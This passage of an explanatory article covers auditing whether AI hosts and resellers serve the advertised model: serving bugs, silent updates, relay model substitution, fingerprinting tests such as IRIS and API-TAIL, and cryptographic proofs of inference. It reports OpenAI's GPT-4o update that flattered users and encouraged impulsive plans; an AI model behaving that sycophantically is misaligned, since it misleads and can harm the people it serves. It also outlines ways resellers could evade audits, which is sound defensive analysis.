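Comparing hosts could also have helped an auditor here, because Amazon and Google sell access to Sonnet 4 too. The bug affected at most 0.18% of requests on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% on Google's. A difference found only on Anthropic's own service would have been better explained by a fault there than by a new version of the model.

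The second bug sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions. A simple search for unexpected characters would have exposed it, and Anthropic has since added such a test. A provider that secretly wanted to save money would have no reason to produce such an obvious error, so the symptom suggests an accident.

The third bug arose in the step that picks the next token, where the server keeps only the most probable tokens and draws one at random. On some chips, parts of this calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers. They could therefore give different results for which token was most probable, and the server could drop that token. Anthropic had patched one form of this problem in December 2024. Replacing the patch with what it thought was a proper fix exposed another bug in a fast, approximate method of sorting the tokens. The results were wrong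 only for some batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A check of log probabilities might have missed this even if Anthropic had offered them, because the model's probabilities could be right while the server picked from them wrongly.

Anthropic's own tests missed all three bugs. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so benchmark scores barely moved, and the scores were already noisy. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had seen problems. The symptoms also differed between platforms, which made the complaints look like random variation.

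Anthropic stated that it never reduces the quality of its models because of demand, the time of day or server load. Outsiders cannot check this directly, but the details make it fairly credible. Anthropic gave the dates, the proportion affected and a technical cause for each bug, and sending short requests to servers built for long ones is an unlikely way to save money. It also kept a dated public record while it investigated. An entry from 12 September in its *Model output quality* (2025) adds Opus 3 to the list of affected models. A customer whose own measurements showed a change in late August could compare the dates.

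The causes in 2026 were in Claude Code itself, not in the weights or the servers that ran them. An integrity check on Anthropic's API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude, would have found nothing wrong, so a customer would have had to test Claude Code as a whole to detect the problem.

Even then, one of the faults was easy to miss. Claude Code normally keeps a record of the model's reasoning, so that the model can later refer back to why it made a change. To save time and cost, Anthropic decided to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. But a bug kept clearing it at every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. An automatic test that starts a new session each time would never trigger the bug. The fault passed code reviews and several kinds of automatic test, and two unrelated experiments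 made it harder for Anthropic's staff to notice.

The instruction to write shorter answers passed several weeks of internal tests, but one test in a broader set that Anthropic ran later showed a 3% drop. If that means a fall from 80% to 77% of tasks solved, a customer would need about 3,400 separate tasks in each period for the drop to be three times the chance variation. Using the same tasks in both periods would reduce that number.

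InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 saved Claude Code sessions from ordinary work, containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it towards editing it straight away. InfoQ notes that Anthropic did not confirm all her claims, but that the symptoms she described closely matched the company's account. Users who save their sessions don't need to guess in advance which condition will trigger a fault.

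Anthropic again wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. The change to the default amount of reasoning makes this statement a little less clear-cut. In the company's own tests, less reasoning had produced slightly worse results, which it accepted in exchange for shorter delays and lower use of customers' allowances. It explained the change inside the product and let users switch back, so calling it fraud would be wrong. But most users kept the new default, and some noticed only that Claude seemed less intelligent.

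### New models behind an old name

A company that develops and serves its own model can replace the weights at any time. Customers who request the model by the same name may then get different answers, even though nobody has tampered with it.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the share of its programs that ran and passed their tests without editing fell from 52% to 10%. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the prime number task rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

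The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found that GPT-4's behaviour had changed in response to certain prompts, but found no evidence for many readers' conclusion that it had become less capable. A model may have an ability that a particular prompt fails to bring out, and further training can change which prompts work. Narayanan and Kapoor also found that the first version of the study had tested only prime numbers. According to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023), they concluded that the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "composite", and the decline disappeared when they tested 500 composite numbers.

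A later version of the study used equal numbers of primes and composites, and the gap between the March and June models remained. The June model answered "composite" 98.7% of the time, as the critics had noticed, but the March model got most numbers of both kinds right. The March model followed an instruction to reason step by step, which the June model did not follow, and scored only 59.6% without it. The critics were therefore right that a changed response to the prompt explains most of the decline, but their claim that the March model was guessing does not fit these results.

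The programming result supports Chen and colleagues' main point more strongly. The June model put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running. After they removed the extra text, 70% of the June model's programs passed, compared with 52% of the March model's. The newer model wrote better programs, but its formatting would still have broken software that expected only code.

An integrity check only has to show that a model's answers changed by more than they normally vary. It doesn't have to determine whether the model got better or worse. Chen and colleagues measured the normal variation in GPT-3.5 by running each version twice on the same opinion questions. The answers differed on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the March and June versions, 27% of answers changed, far more than chance would explain.

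They could make this comparison because OpenAI offered both versions under separate dates. Dated versions also help a customer interpret an alarm. If answers change only under the general name, an update is the natural explanation. If they change under a fixed date, the provider has either made a mistake or broken its promise to keep that version unchanged. Fixed versions show little about what happens between their dates, so *ChatLog* (2023) describes how researchers repeatedly asked ChatGPT questions from 21 benchmarks, some daily and some monthly.

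In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, to a version that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company began the update on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In less than a week, users of "GPT-4o" had received the old model, the new model, the new model with different instructions, and then the old model again.

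Comparing the model's replies with saved ones would probably have detected the update, since the text tests described earlier could detect even brief fine-tuning. Benchmarks would have been much less useful. OpenAI's own evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway.

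A customer who noticed the change would have found little public explanation for it. OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little information. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. It promised to announce even subtle updates and to describe their known limitations.

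### Working out the cause of an alarm

Honest faults seem to be common enough that an alarm alone is weak evidence of fraud. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 hosts serve a model, 20 have a serious fault and two secretly serve a cheaper copy. A test detects 90% of both kinds and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other 78 hosts. On average it flags 18 faulty hosts, 1.8 dishonest ones and 3.9 with nothing wrong. The chance that a flagged host is dishonest is then

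$$\frac{1.8}{18 + 1.8 + 3.9} \approx 8\% .$$

Other evidence can raise or lower this figure. The table gives the pattern that each explanation would normally produce.

| Evidence | Fault | Authorised update | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated model version | Answers may change under a fixed date | Answers change only under the general name | Answers may change under a fixed date |
| Change log | The provider adds an entry after finding the cause | An entry matches the start of the change | No entry, or a false one |
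| Disclosed precision | Answers may match no known version of the model | Answers match the newly stated precision | Answers match a cheaper copy than the stated one |
| Repeated measurement | The change may come and go with load or server, and ends after a repair | The change starts on one date and lasts | The change lasts, or appears when it saves the most |
| Comparison across hosts | Hosts with the same software may share it | It appears wherever hosts install the update | It is usually limited to one host |

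A false statement about precision would be the most direct evidence. If a host claims to use 16-bit weights, but its answers match a 4-bit copy and clearly differ from a 16-bit copy on the same software, an innocent explanation is hard to find, though an engineer may have loaded the wrong file. If the suspected copy is 8-bit, the available tests are often too weak to support the accusation.

A quick repair after a complaint proves little, because a dishonest provider can restore the right model and blame a bug. An explanation that outsiders can reproduce is much better evidence of an honest mistake. For example, anyone could test the template fault with the same weights and the same version of vLLM. An auditor should therefore keep the original requests, replies and dates, and ask the provider for the cause. If one host reports several faults over a year and each made the model cheaper to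 run, the auditor has good reason to stop treating them as accidents.

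## Resellers that answer some requests with a cheaper model

Many customers buy access to a model from a reseller, which passes each request to the company that runs the model and returns the answer. A reseller can send nine requests out of ten to the advertised model and the tenth to a cheaper one. It doesn't have to break into anything to do this, and the customer sees only the text of the answer, not which model produced it.

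### The relay market in 2026

The leading American AI companies do not sell to customers in China, so many people there use a relay, also known as a transfer station. The relay's operator collects accounts at the AI companies, gives customers its own access keys, and forwards their requests. Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* reports that the security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data and later more than 80,000. Nearly all of the first 10,867 ran one of two free programs by the same developer. These figures count servers, and one business may run several. Team Cymru saw 17 relays send traffic straight to Anthropic, but it could not read the requests or the answers, so its count does not show how many relays swap models.

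Resellers offer very large discounts. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) describes a package that provided $3,333 of official Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, less than two cents on the dollar. The ten cheapest of the 49 relays Lenhard tracks had median discounts between 94.1% and 97.8%. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, puts the lowest prices for Anthropic's models at about 10% of the official ones. The trade is fairly open. According to The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, an occupant of one Beijing office building said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude.

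Either a cheaper model or theft would explain such prices. Hackaday's *Cheap AI Token Resellers* (2026) describes operators who open accounts in bulk for the free credit, pay with stolen cards, cancel payments afterwards, or send their customers' requests through another company's support chatbot. An operator who gets genuine answers almost free saves little by swapping the model. However, AI companies close such accounts when they find them, and the operator could then use a cheaper model to keep the service running.

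Tom's Hardware lists model substitution among the practices that keep relay prices low. *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a post by a Chinese author on the forum LessWrong, says that many relays may disguise cheaper models as Western ones. Both claims are allegations rather than measured results.

### Fingerprints from three unofficial resellers

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested whether shadow APIs, their term for unofficial resellers' services, provide the models they advertise. A shadow API sells access to a named commercial model through the reseller's own accounts, works in regions the developer has blocked, and has no public record of where its answers come from.

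Researchers found the resellers through code published with academic papers. Among papers accepted at two large conferences in 2024, 92 had public code that called a language model over the internet, and 21 of these used a shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for the addresses of those APIs and found 17 resellers and 187 papers that had used them. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 resellers, and four have since closed.

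Between September and December 2025, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three resellers, for a total of 24 endpoints. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends a set of crafted questions and finds the known model whose answers are closest. At 11 endpoints (46%), the closest match was not the advertised model. At three more, the match was right but the answers were unusually far from those of the official service.

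| Model sold | Endpoints that failed | Closest match | Compared with the model sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 | GLM-4-9B | Much smaller |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | Qwen2.5-7B | Small open model |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1 | Gemma-2-9B | Much smaller |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 2 | DeepSeek-Chat | No reasoning before the answer |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1 | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Earlier release |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | GPT-4o | Larger |
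| GPT-5-mini | 1 | GPT-5 | Larger |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Newer |

Four of the 11 endpoints matched a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered, which is hard to explain as cost-cutting. But one reseller charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so it could have made a profit with either version.

Some of the matches are doubtful. The two GPT-5 endpoints matched GLM-4-9B, a 9-billion-weight model, but scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a 2025 mathematics competition. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, scored 3% on the same problems. LLMmap picks the closest model in its database, and neither endpoint was very close to GLM-4-9B. The reseller may have served a model missing from the database, or a mixture of GPT-5 and something cheaper. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues treat a match as supporting evidence, not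 proof.

The researchers tested LLMmap on endpoints they had set up themselves. It wrongly flagged an honest endpoint 3% of the time and missed a substitution 5% of the time. A 3% false-alarm rate would account for fewer than one of the 11 failures. But the trial had only three honest endpoints, so it gives little evidence of how often LLMmap would wrongly flag honest resellers with unusual settings.

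A reseller could pass the fingerprint test and still give worse answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three resellers, but it answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly there, compared with 84% on Google's own service. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced the model's reasoning to save money. Higher prices did not indicate better answers. Researchers who used these endpoints could also have drawn the wrong conclusions about safety. When tested with one method of getting harmful answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness on the official service and about 0.67 at the resellers.

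The 46% figure comes from 24 endpoints at three resellers in late 2025 and can't be reliably extended to 80,000 relays. It also doesn't show whether a failing endpoint used a different model for every request or only some. GateScope, a 2026 study cited in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026), recorded silent downgrades and model switches at other resellers.

### How many requests an auditor needs

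Suppose that a reseller sends a random fraction $e$ of requests to a substitute, and that an auditor can recognise a substituted answer with probability $q$. Zhang, Zhang and Qin call a recognisable answer a tell. Each request then produces a tell with probability $eq$, and the chance of seeing none in $m$ requests is

$$(1 - eq)^m \approx \exp(-eqm) .$$

To reduce this chance to $d$, the auditor needs about

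$$m = \frac{\ln(1/d)}{eq}$$

requests. With $e = 0.1$, $q = 0.42$ and $d = 0.05$, this gives 72 requests. With $e = 0.01$, it gives 714. Better recognition helps only up to a point. Even an auditor who recognised every substituted answer would need about 300 requests at $e = 0.01$ to keep the chance of a miss down to 5%. A sample of 200 would contain no substituted answers about 13% of the time.

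This assumes that honest answers never look like tells. If 1% of them do, an auditor who sends 72 requests and reports a change after a single tell would accuse an honest reseller slightly more than half the time, since $1 - 0.99^{72} \approx 0.52$. The auditor has to wait for several tells, which takes more requests. With 180 requests, an honest reseller produces 1.8 tells on average, and one that substitutes 10% of answers produces about nine. If the auditor reports a change only after five or more tells, the chance of accusing the honest reseller and the chance of missing the dishonest one are both below 5%.

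| Fraction substituted | Requests if honest answers never look like tells | Requests if 1% of them do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72 | about 180 |
| 1% | 714 | about 7,600 |

The number of requests rises so steeply in the last row because the auditor has to distinguish a tell rate of 1.41% from one of 1%. If $a$ is the rate of false tells, substitution adds $me(q - a)$ tells on average, while chance moves the total by about $\sqrt{ma(1-a)}$. For small $e$, the number of requests needed is therefore proportional to $1/e^2$. Halving the substituted fraction quadruples this number, but would only double it if there were no false tells.

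The lowest substitution rates are the hardest to detect, but they also save the reseller the least money. If requests cost roughly the same, a reseller that answers 1% of them with a cheaper model saves at most about 1% of what it pays for the original model.

### IRIS and random strings

IRIS, a method by Zhang, Zhang and Qin, relies on language models being bad at choosing randomly. The auditor asks for a coin flip, a number in a given range, or a short string of random digits. Each model has its own biases, such as favouring certain digits or avoiding repeats.

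The auditor first collects answers from a trusted endpoint and from likely substitutes. A program takes 179 measurements of each answer, including how often each symbol appears and which symbols tend to follow which. A classifier trained on these measurements estimates the probability that an answer came from the advertised model. The auditor counts an answer as a tell if this probability is low enough.

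A stricter cut-off gives fewer false tells but misses more substituted answers. For each candidate cut-off, IRIS measures $a$ and $q$ on labelled answers and calculates how many requests are needed to reach the desired error rates. It then selects the type of question and the cut-off that need the fewest requests. The whole plan is fixed before the auditor contacts the reseller, so the auditor can't keep testing until a suspicious result turns up.

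The share of tells, $f$, also gives an estimate of the substituted fraction:

$$\hat{e} = \frac{f - a}{q - a} .$$

For example, if 12 of 80 answers are tells, $f$ is 0.15. With $a = 0.01$ and $q = 0.42$, the estimate is 34%. If the substitute is not among the models the auditor sampled, $q$ is unknown, but setting it to 1 gives a lower bound, here 14%.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin simulated dishonest resellers by mixing real answers from 17 models on OpenRouter. With 80 requests and 30% of answers substituted, the test's average power (its chance of detecting the substitution) was 0.85, and its false-alarm rate was 1.7%. That average covers only 218 of the 272 pairs of models. They excluded the other 54 pairs, many of them closely related models such as two Qwen models, as too hard to tell apart. If the test never detected substitution in those pairs, the average over all pairs would be 0.68. When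 the substitute was missing from the auditor's samples, power fell only from 0.85 to 0.78.

The test also detects differences that may be legitimate. When several providers served the same open model, IRIS distinguished the providers in 14 of 15 pairs. Zhang, Zhang and Qin attribute this to quantisation and to differences in low-level software. A customer might object to quantisation, but low-level software normally differs among honest providers. Changing the temperature had much less effect than swapping the model, with an estimated substituted fraction of 0.04 compared with 0.53.

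### One-word answers

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses even shorter answers. When asked 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max returned 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly returned 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly returned 53. The full test has ten such questions, including a favourite colour and a random city, in each of four languages. Bruckner collected answers from 165 models on OpenRouter for $34.44 in total.

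The auditor compares how often each answer appears at the reseller and at a trusted endpoint. The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two sets of frequencies and $M$ is their average, it is

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = H(M) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(P) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(Q), \qquad H(P) = -\sum_x P(x) \log_2 P(x) .$$

The entropy $H$ measures how varied the answers are. The divergence is 0 when the frequencies are the same and 1 when the two sources never give the same answer. The auditor averages the divergence over all questions and rejects the reseller's claim if the average exceeds a threshold.

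With about 120 requests, Bruckner could set the threshold so that the false alarm and miss rates were both 10.6%. With all 40 questions and about 600 requests, both fell to 7.3%. In these trials every answer came from the same wrong model, and Bruckner did not report a test in which only some answers did.

An average distance is poorly suited to detecting partial substitution. Suppose the advertised model always answers 42 and the substitute always answers 47. The divergence is 1 if the reseller swaps every request, but only 0.052 if it swaps a tenth of them. Bruckner's median divergence between two halves of the same model's answers to one question was 0.075, so such a small shift would normally be indistinguishable from noise. For a model as predictable as Qwen3-Max, the auditor could instead count unexpected answers, and a single 47 would suggest substitution. Most models vary their answers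 too much for this to work on every question.

A model's fingerprint also changed with its provider. The median distance between fingerprints of the same model from two providers was 0.227, compared with 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.463 between different models. In ten of 34 pairs, the fingerprints of the same model from two providers were further apart than those of the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Bruckner notes that new weights, permitted quantisation or caching could cause this, and does not accuse anyone of fraud. The test also found that the answers of Palmyra X5, sold as its developer's own model, were indistinguishable from those of an open Qwen model.

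The test doesn't work on models that always reason before they answer, because the reasoning changes how they produce the single word. These models include some of the most expensive ones, which resellers have the most to gain from replacing.

### Allowing for differences between honest providers

Honest providers differ in their settings as well as in hardware and rounding. They choose their own default temperature and may exclude unlikely tokens when sampling. Some apply a repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to reuse a word, or put a standard instruction before every request. Few document all of these settings. An auditor who compares resellers with one reference set-up may therefore flag one that runs the right weights with different settings.

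*API-TAIL* separates these settings from substitution by measuring how probable the answers are under the advertised model. A different setting slightly raises or lowers the probabilities across the whole batch, while partial substitution leaves most answers unchanged and adds a few that are very improbable.

The auditor runs the advertised model locally and finds the probability $p_t$ that it gives to each token of a returned answer. The surprisal of a token is $-\ln p_t$, so unlikely tokens score high. The method adds up the surprisals, subtracts the total expected if the model had written the answer itself, and divides by the standard deviation:

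$$z = \frac{\sum_t \left(-\ln p_t - H_t\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}} .$$

Here $H_t$ is the expected surprisal at position $t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ is its variance. For example, suppose the model would pick one token 90% of the time and another 10% at each of 20 positions. Its own answers would contain two unlikely tokens on average. An answer with seven would have $z = (7 - 2)/\sqrt{20 \times 0.9 \times 0.1} = 3.7$.

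The auditor then repeats the calculation at different temperatures and keeps the temperature at which the batch's scores sum to roughly zero. This removes most of the shift that legitimate settings cause. Finally, the auditor counts the answers that still score above 3.

To set a threshold for this count, the auditor generates honest answers locally under 16 to 19 different settings. For each setting, the auditor finds a count that honest batches exceed at most 5% of the time, then uses the highest of these counts as the threshold. It ranged from five to eight in a batch of 200. When the researchers left out repetition penalties and similar settings, the test flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits with short answers.

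They tested 26 apparently honest endpoints serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B. The providers documented no hidden instructions, obeyed the requested temperature, and advertised 8-bit or 16-bit weights or no particular precision. The false-alarm rate was at most 0.069 for every endpoint. Nobody had independently verified what the endpoints were running, but the low rates are at least consistent with the providers being honest.

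To test substitution, the researchers mixed real answers from cheaper models with answers they had generated from the advertised model. The table shows the statistical power when 10% of 200 answers came from a cheaper model.

| Model sold | Substitute | Answers of up to 30 tokens | Answers of up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0.42 | 0.00 |
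| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The three settings with power below 0.69 all involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the advertised model. When its developer served it with default settings and long answers, the test almost never detected it, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted. The same release was much easier to detect when another provider served it, so something about the developer's set-up, and not just the weights, must have made it hard to detect.

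These results are much better than those of the text tests described earlier for quantised models. Neither model equality testing nor the rank-based test detected 10% substitution on short answers when adapted to allow for the same range of honest settings. However, *API-TAIL* would do poorly against very low substitution rates. At 1%, a batch of 200 contains two substituted answers on average, which is below the threshold even if the test recognises both.

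Customers may also disagree about which settings are legitimate. In 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, the test flagged a provider that openly added its own instructions. Providers that used 4-bit weights passed on short answers, so customers can't rely on the test to settle a dispute about precision.

### Watermarks in reasoning summaries

Some services hide a model's reasoning but show the customer a short summary of it. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes SUMMARK, a method that watermarks these summaries. An auditor assigns each model a secret set of words and trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words slightly more often. Anyone who knows the words can then count them to check which model wrote the summary.

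At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this method detected an average of 97.5% to 100% of swaps, depending on the subject. But the company serving the model has to install the add-on, so a customer can't use the method on an unwilling provider. It also checks only the summary, so a different model could have written the answer. Translating the summaries into another language and back reduced average detection to 79%. In the worst case, a substitute trained to imitate genuine summaries passed 63% of the time.

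### What a reseller could do to evade the tests

The table lists what each method requires and its most obvious weakness.

| Method | Reference | Possible evasion |
|---|---|---|
| IRIS | Answers from a trusted endpoint, and preferably from likely substitutes | Recognise requests for random strings and send them to the real model |
| One-word answers | Answers from a trusted endpoint | Recognise the questions, or swap too few answers to move the average |
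| *API-TAIL* | The model's weights and a machine to run them | Use a close relative of the advertised model, or swap very few answers |
| SUMMARK | Secret words and an add-on installed by the provider | Rewrite or imitate the summaries, or replace only the answer |

*API-TAIL* needs the model's weights, so an auditor can't use it on Claude or GPT-5, the models that relay customers mostly want. For these, the auditor can use IRIS or one-word answers and buy the reference answers from the developer. A customer who uses a relay because the developer won't sell to them would need someone else to collect those answers.

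Requests for random numbers stand out on an account that otherwise sends programming questions, so a reseller could recognise the audit. Bruckner suggests rewording and translating the requests for each audit, but has not yet tested whether the fingerprint still works after rewording. *API-TAIL* is harder to recognise because it uses ordinary questions and sends each one once. A reseller could also store its answers and return them when a question is repeated. Bruckner checked OpenRouter for this by looking for answers that never varied and arrived unusually fast, and found no sign of it.

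A reseller could also train the cheap model to imitate the expensive one's fingerprint. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite GhostPrint, a 2026 study in which this worked against fingerprinting tests. Imitating answers to a few known questions is much easier than imitating answers to everything customers might ask, so an auditor is safer using a wide range of questions.

The formula for $m$ also assumes that the reseller picks requests at random. A reseller could instead use the advertised model for the first 500 requests from every new account. An auditor who opened an account and sent 200 requests would then get no answers from the cheaper model, so even a very good test would miss the substitution. Resellers have a reason to try this now that websites offer to test relays and some sellers display badges saying that their models passed. An auditor should therefore test from accounts in normal use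 and keep testing. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest sending a few test questions every day or every few thousand requests.

A customer who catches a relay substituting a cheaper model may not be able to do much about it, because the operator is often anonymous and the AI company prohibits the resale. The customer can still stop paying and discard any results that depended on which model produced them.

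## Proofs and attested hardware in place of test queries

A test query checks only one answer, so a reseller that swaps the model on 1% of requests can go undetected through a long audit, and a provider that recognises the test inputs can pass every test. A provider could instead attach evidence to every answer, either a mathematical proof that the agreed weights produced it or a processor-signed report identifying the program and weights in use. Outsiders can't produce this evidence, so both approaches require the provider's cooperation.

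### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

Multiplying matrices is most of the work of running a neural network, and checking a product takes much less work than computing it. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad AB = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 50 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose a server is asked for the matrix product $AB$ and returns a matrix $C$ with 51 in place of 50. The client picks a list of numbers $r$ and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$, which should be equal if $C$ is right.

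| $r$ | $Br$ | $A(Br)$ | $Cr$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | The client sees the error |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | The client misses the error |

With $r = (1, 0)$, the client multiplies the second column, which contains the error, by zero. A server that knew this $r$ in advance could put anything in that column. If it knew that the client would use $(1, 1)$, it could return 42 and 51 in the bottom row, which still add up to 93. The client therefore has to choose $r$ at random, after the server has given its answer.

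If each entry of $r$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, a wrong product passes one check at most half the time, and passes 20 independent checks less than once in a million times. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices the standard way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while one check takes about 50 million.

### How SafetyNets checks a whole network

A client could check every layer of a network this way, but the server would have to send all the values that pass between the layers. *SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) links the checks so that the server sends only the final outputs and a short proof.

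Their method turns lists of numbers into polynomials. The bottom row of the product above, (43, 50), becomes $43 + 7t$, which equals 43 at $t = 0$ and 50 at $t = 1$. The false row, (43, 51), becomes $43 + 8t$. The two agree only at $t = 0$, so a client who picks $t$ at random from a huge range will almost certainly see a difference. A large matrix needs a polynomial with more variables, but one wrong entry still changes its value almost everywhere. The client and server do all the arithmetic modulo a large prime $p$, keeping only the remainder after dividing by $p$.

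For a layer with weights $W$, inputs $Y$ and outputs $Z = WY$, the polynomial for the outputs at a random point $(q, r)$ is a sum:

$$\tilde{Z}(q, r) = \sum_{j} \tilde{W}(q, j)\, \tilde{Y}(j, r) .$$

The tildes mark the polynomial versions, and $j$ runs over all combinations of zeros and ones that label the layer's inputs. The client checks the sum with the sum-check protocol, in which the server must answer random challenges that test its claim. For example, the values of the polynomial $g(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + 3x_2 + x_1 x_2$ at the four combinations of 0 and 1 sum to 11.

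1. The server claims that the sum is 11 and sends $h(x_1) = g(x_1, 0) + g(x_1, 1) = 5x_1 + 3$. The client checks that $h(0) + h(1) = 3 + 8 = 11$.
2. The client picks a random value for $x_1$, say 4, and works out $h(4) = 23$. The server now has to show that $g(4, 0) + g(4, 1) = 23$.
3. The server sends $g(4, x_2) = 8 + 7x_2$, and the client checks that $8 + 15 = 23$.
4. The client picks a random value for $x_2$, say 5, which gives 43. It then computes $g(4, 5)$ for itself and also gets 43.

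A server that claimed 12 would have to start by sending a false polynomial, such as $6x_1 + 3$, which agrees with the true one only at $x_1 = 0$. At $x_1 = 4$ it gives 27, another false sum that the server would have to defend, and the client would find the mismatch when it computed $g$ at the end. With $n$ variables and a polynomial of degree $d$, a false claim goes undetected with probability at most $nd/p$. The protocol takes only $n$ rounds, even though the full sum has $2^n$ terms.

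In SafetyNets, the client works backwards from the network's outputs. One sum-check reduces the claim about a layer's outputs to claims about one value of $\tilde{W}$ and one value of $\tilde{Y}$. The client knows the weights, so it calculates the value of $\tilde{W}$ itself. A second sum-check carries the claim about $\tilde{Y}$ back through the activation function, the simple operation that follows each multiplication, to the previous layer. The last remaining claim is about the original inputs, which the client can check directly.

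### What SafetyNets cost and what it ruled out

Ghodsi and colleagues timed the method on a speech-recognition network with three hidden layers of 2,000 neurons. Producing the proofs added 5% to the server's running time. The client checked a batch 8 to 82 times faster than it could have run the network, and for 2,048 inputs the client and server exchanged less than 8 KB. The chance of missing a wrong computation was below one in a billion.

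The client rejects the whole batch if any answer is wrong, so the method is good at detecting partial substitution. A provider that swaps 1% of answers has a 92% chance of including at least one swapped answer in a batch of 256. The amount of computation the client saves depends on batch size, because it has to go through all the weights once per batch, however small the batch is. Someone who sends one picture at a time would save little compared with running the network locally.

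The proof handles only addition and multiplication, so the network can't use relu or take the largest of several values. Ghodsi and colleagues replaced relu with squaring and trained new networks, which did about as well as ordinary ones on their three tasks and reached 99.4% accuracy on handwritten digits. But an owner could not use the method on an existing network such as VGG-Face. Squaring also makes numbers grow quickly, so squaring 2 just six times gives $2^{64}$, which exceeds $2^{61} - 1$, the smaller of the two primes they used. Their networks had three or four layers, and I would not expect the approach to work with dozens.

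*VeriML* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2019) points out that the client also has to know the weights. An owner with a reference model knows them, but a customer of a closed model does not.

 

### Proofs for language models

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*), so the provider doesn't need to share the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without disclosing them. It then sends each answer with a proof that the committed weights produce that answer to that prompt.

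Most newer proofs also don't need a back-and-forth between the provider and the verifier. The provider derives each random question by hashing everything it has written so far. Changing any part of the proof changes the later questions, so the provider can't choose a convenient question first and fit a false answer to it. Anyone can check the finished proof later.

Lookup tables are used for functions that are hard to represent with polynomials. For relu on whole numbers from −2 to 2, the table would contain the pairs (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). If a provider claims an output of 1 for an input of −1, the table has no matching pair. A large model needs a huge number of lookups. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, counts 108 billion in one proof covering 4,096 tokens.

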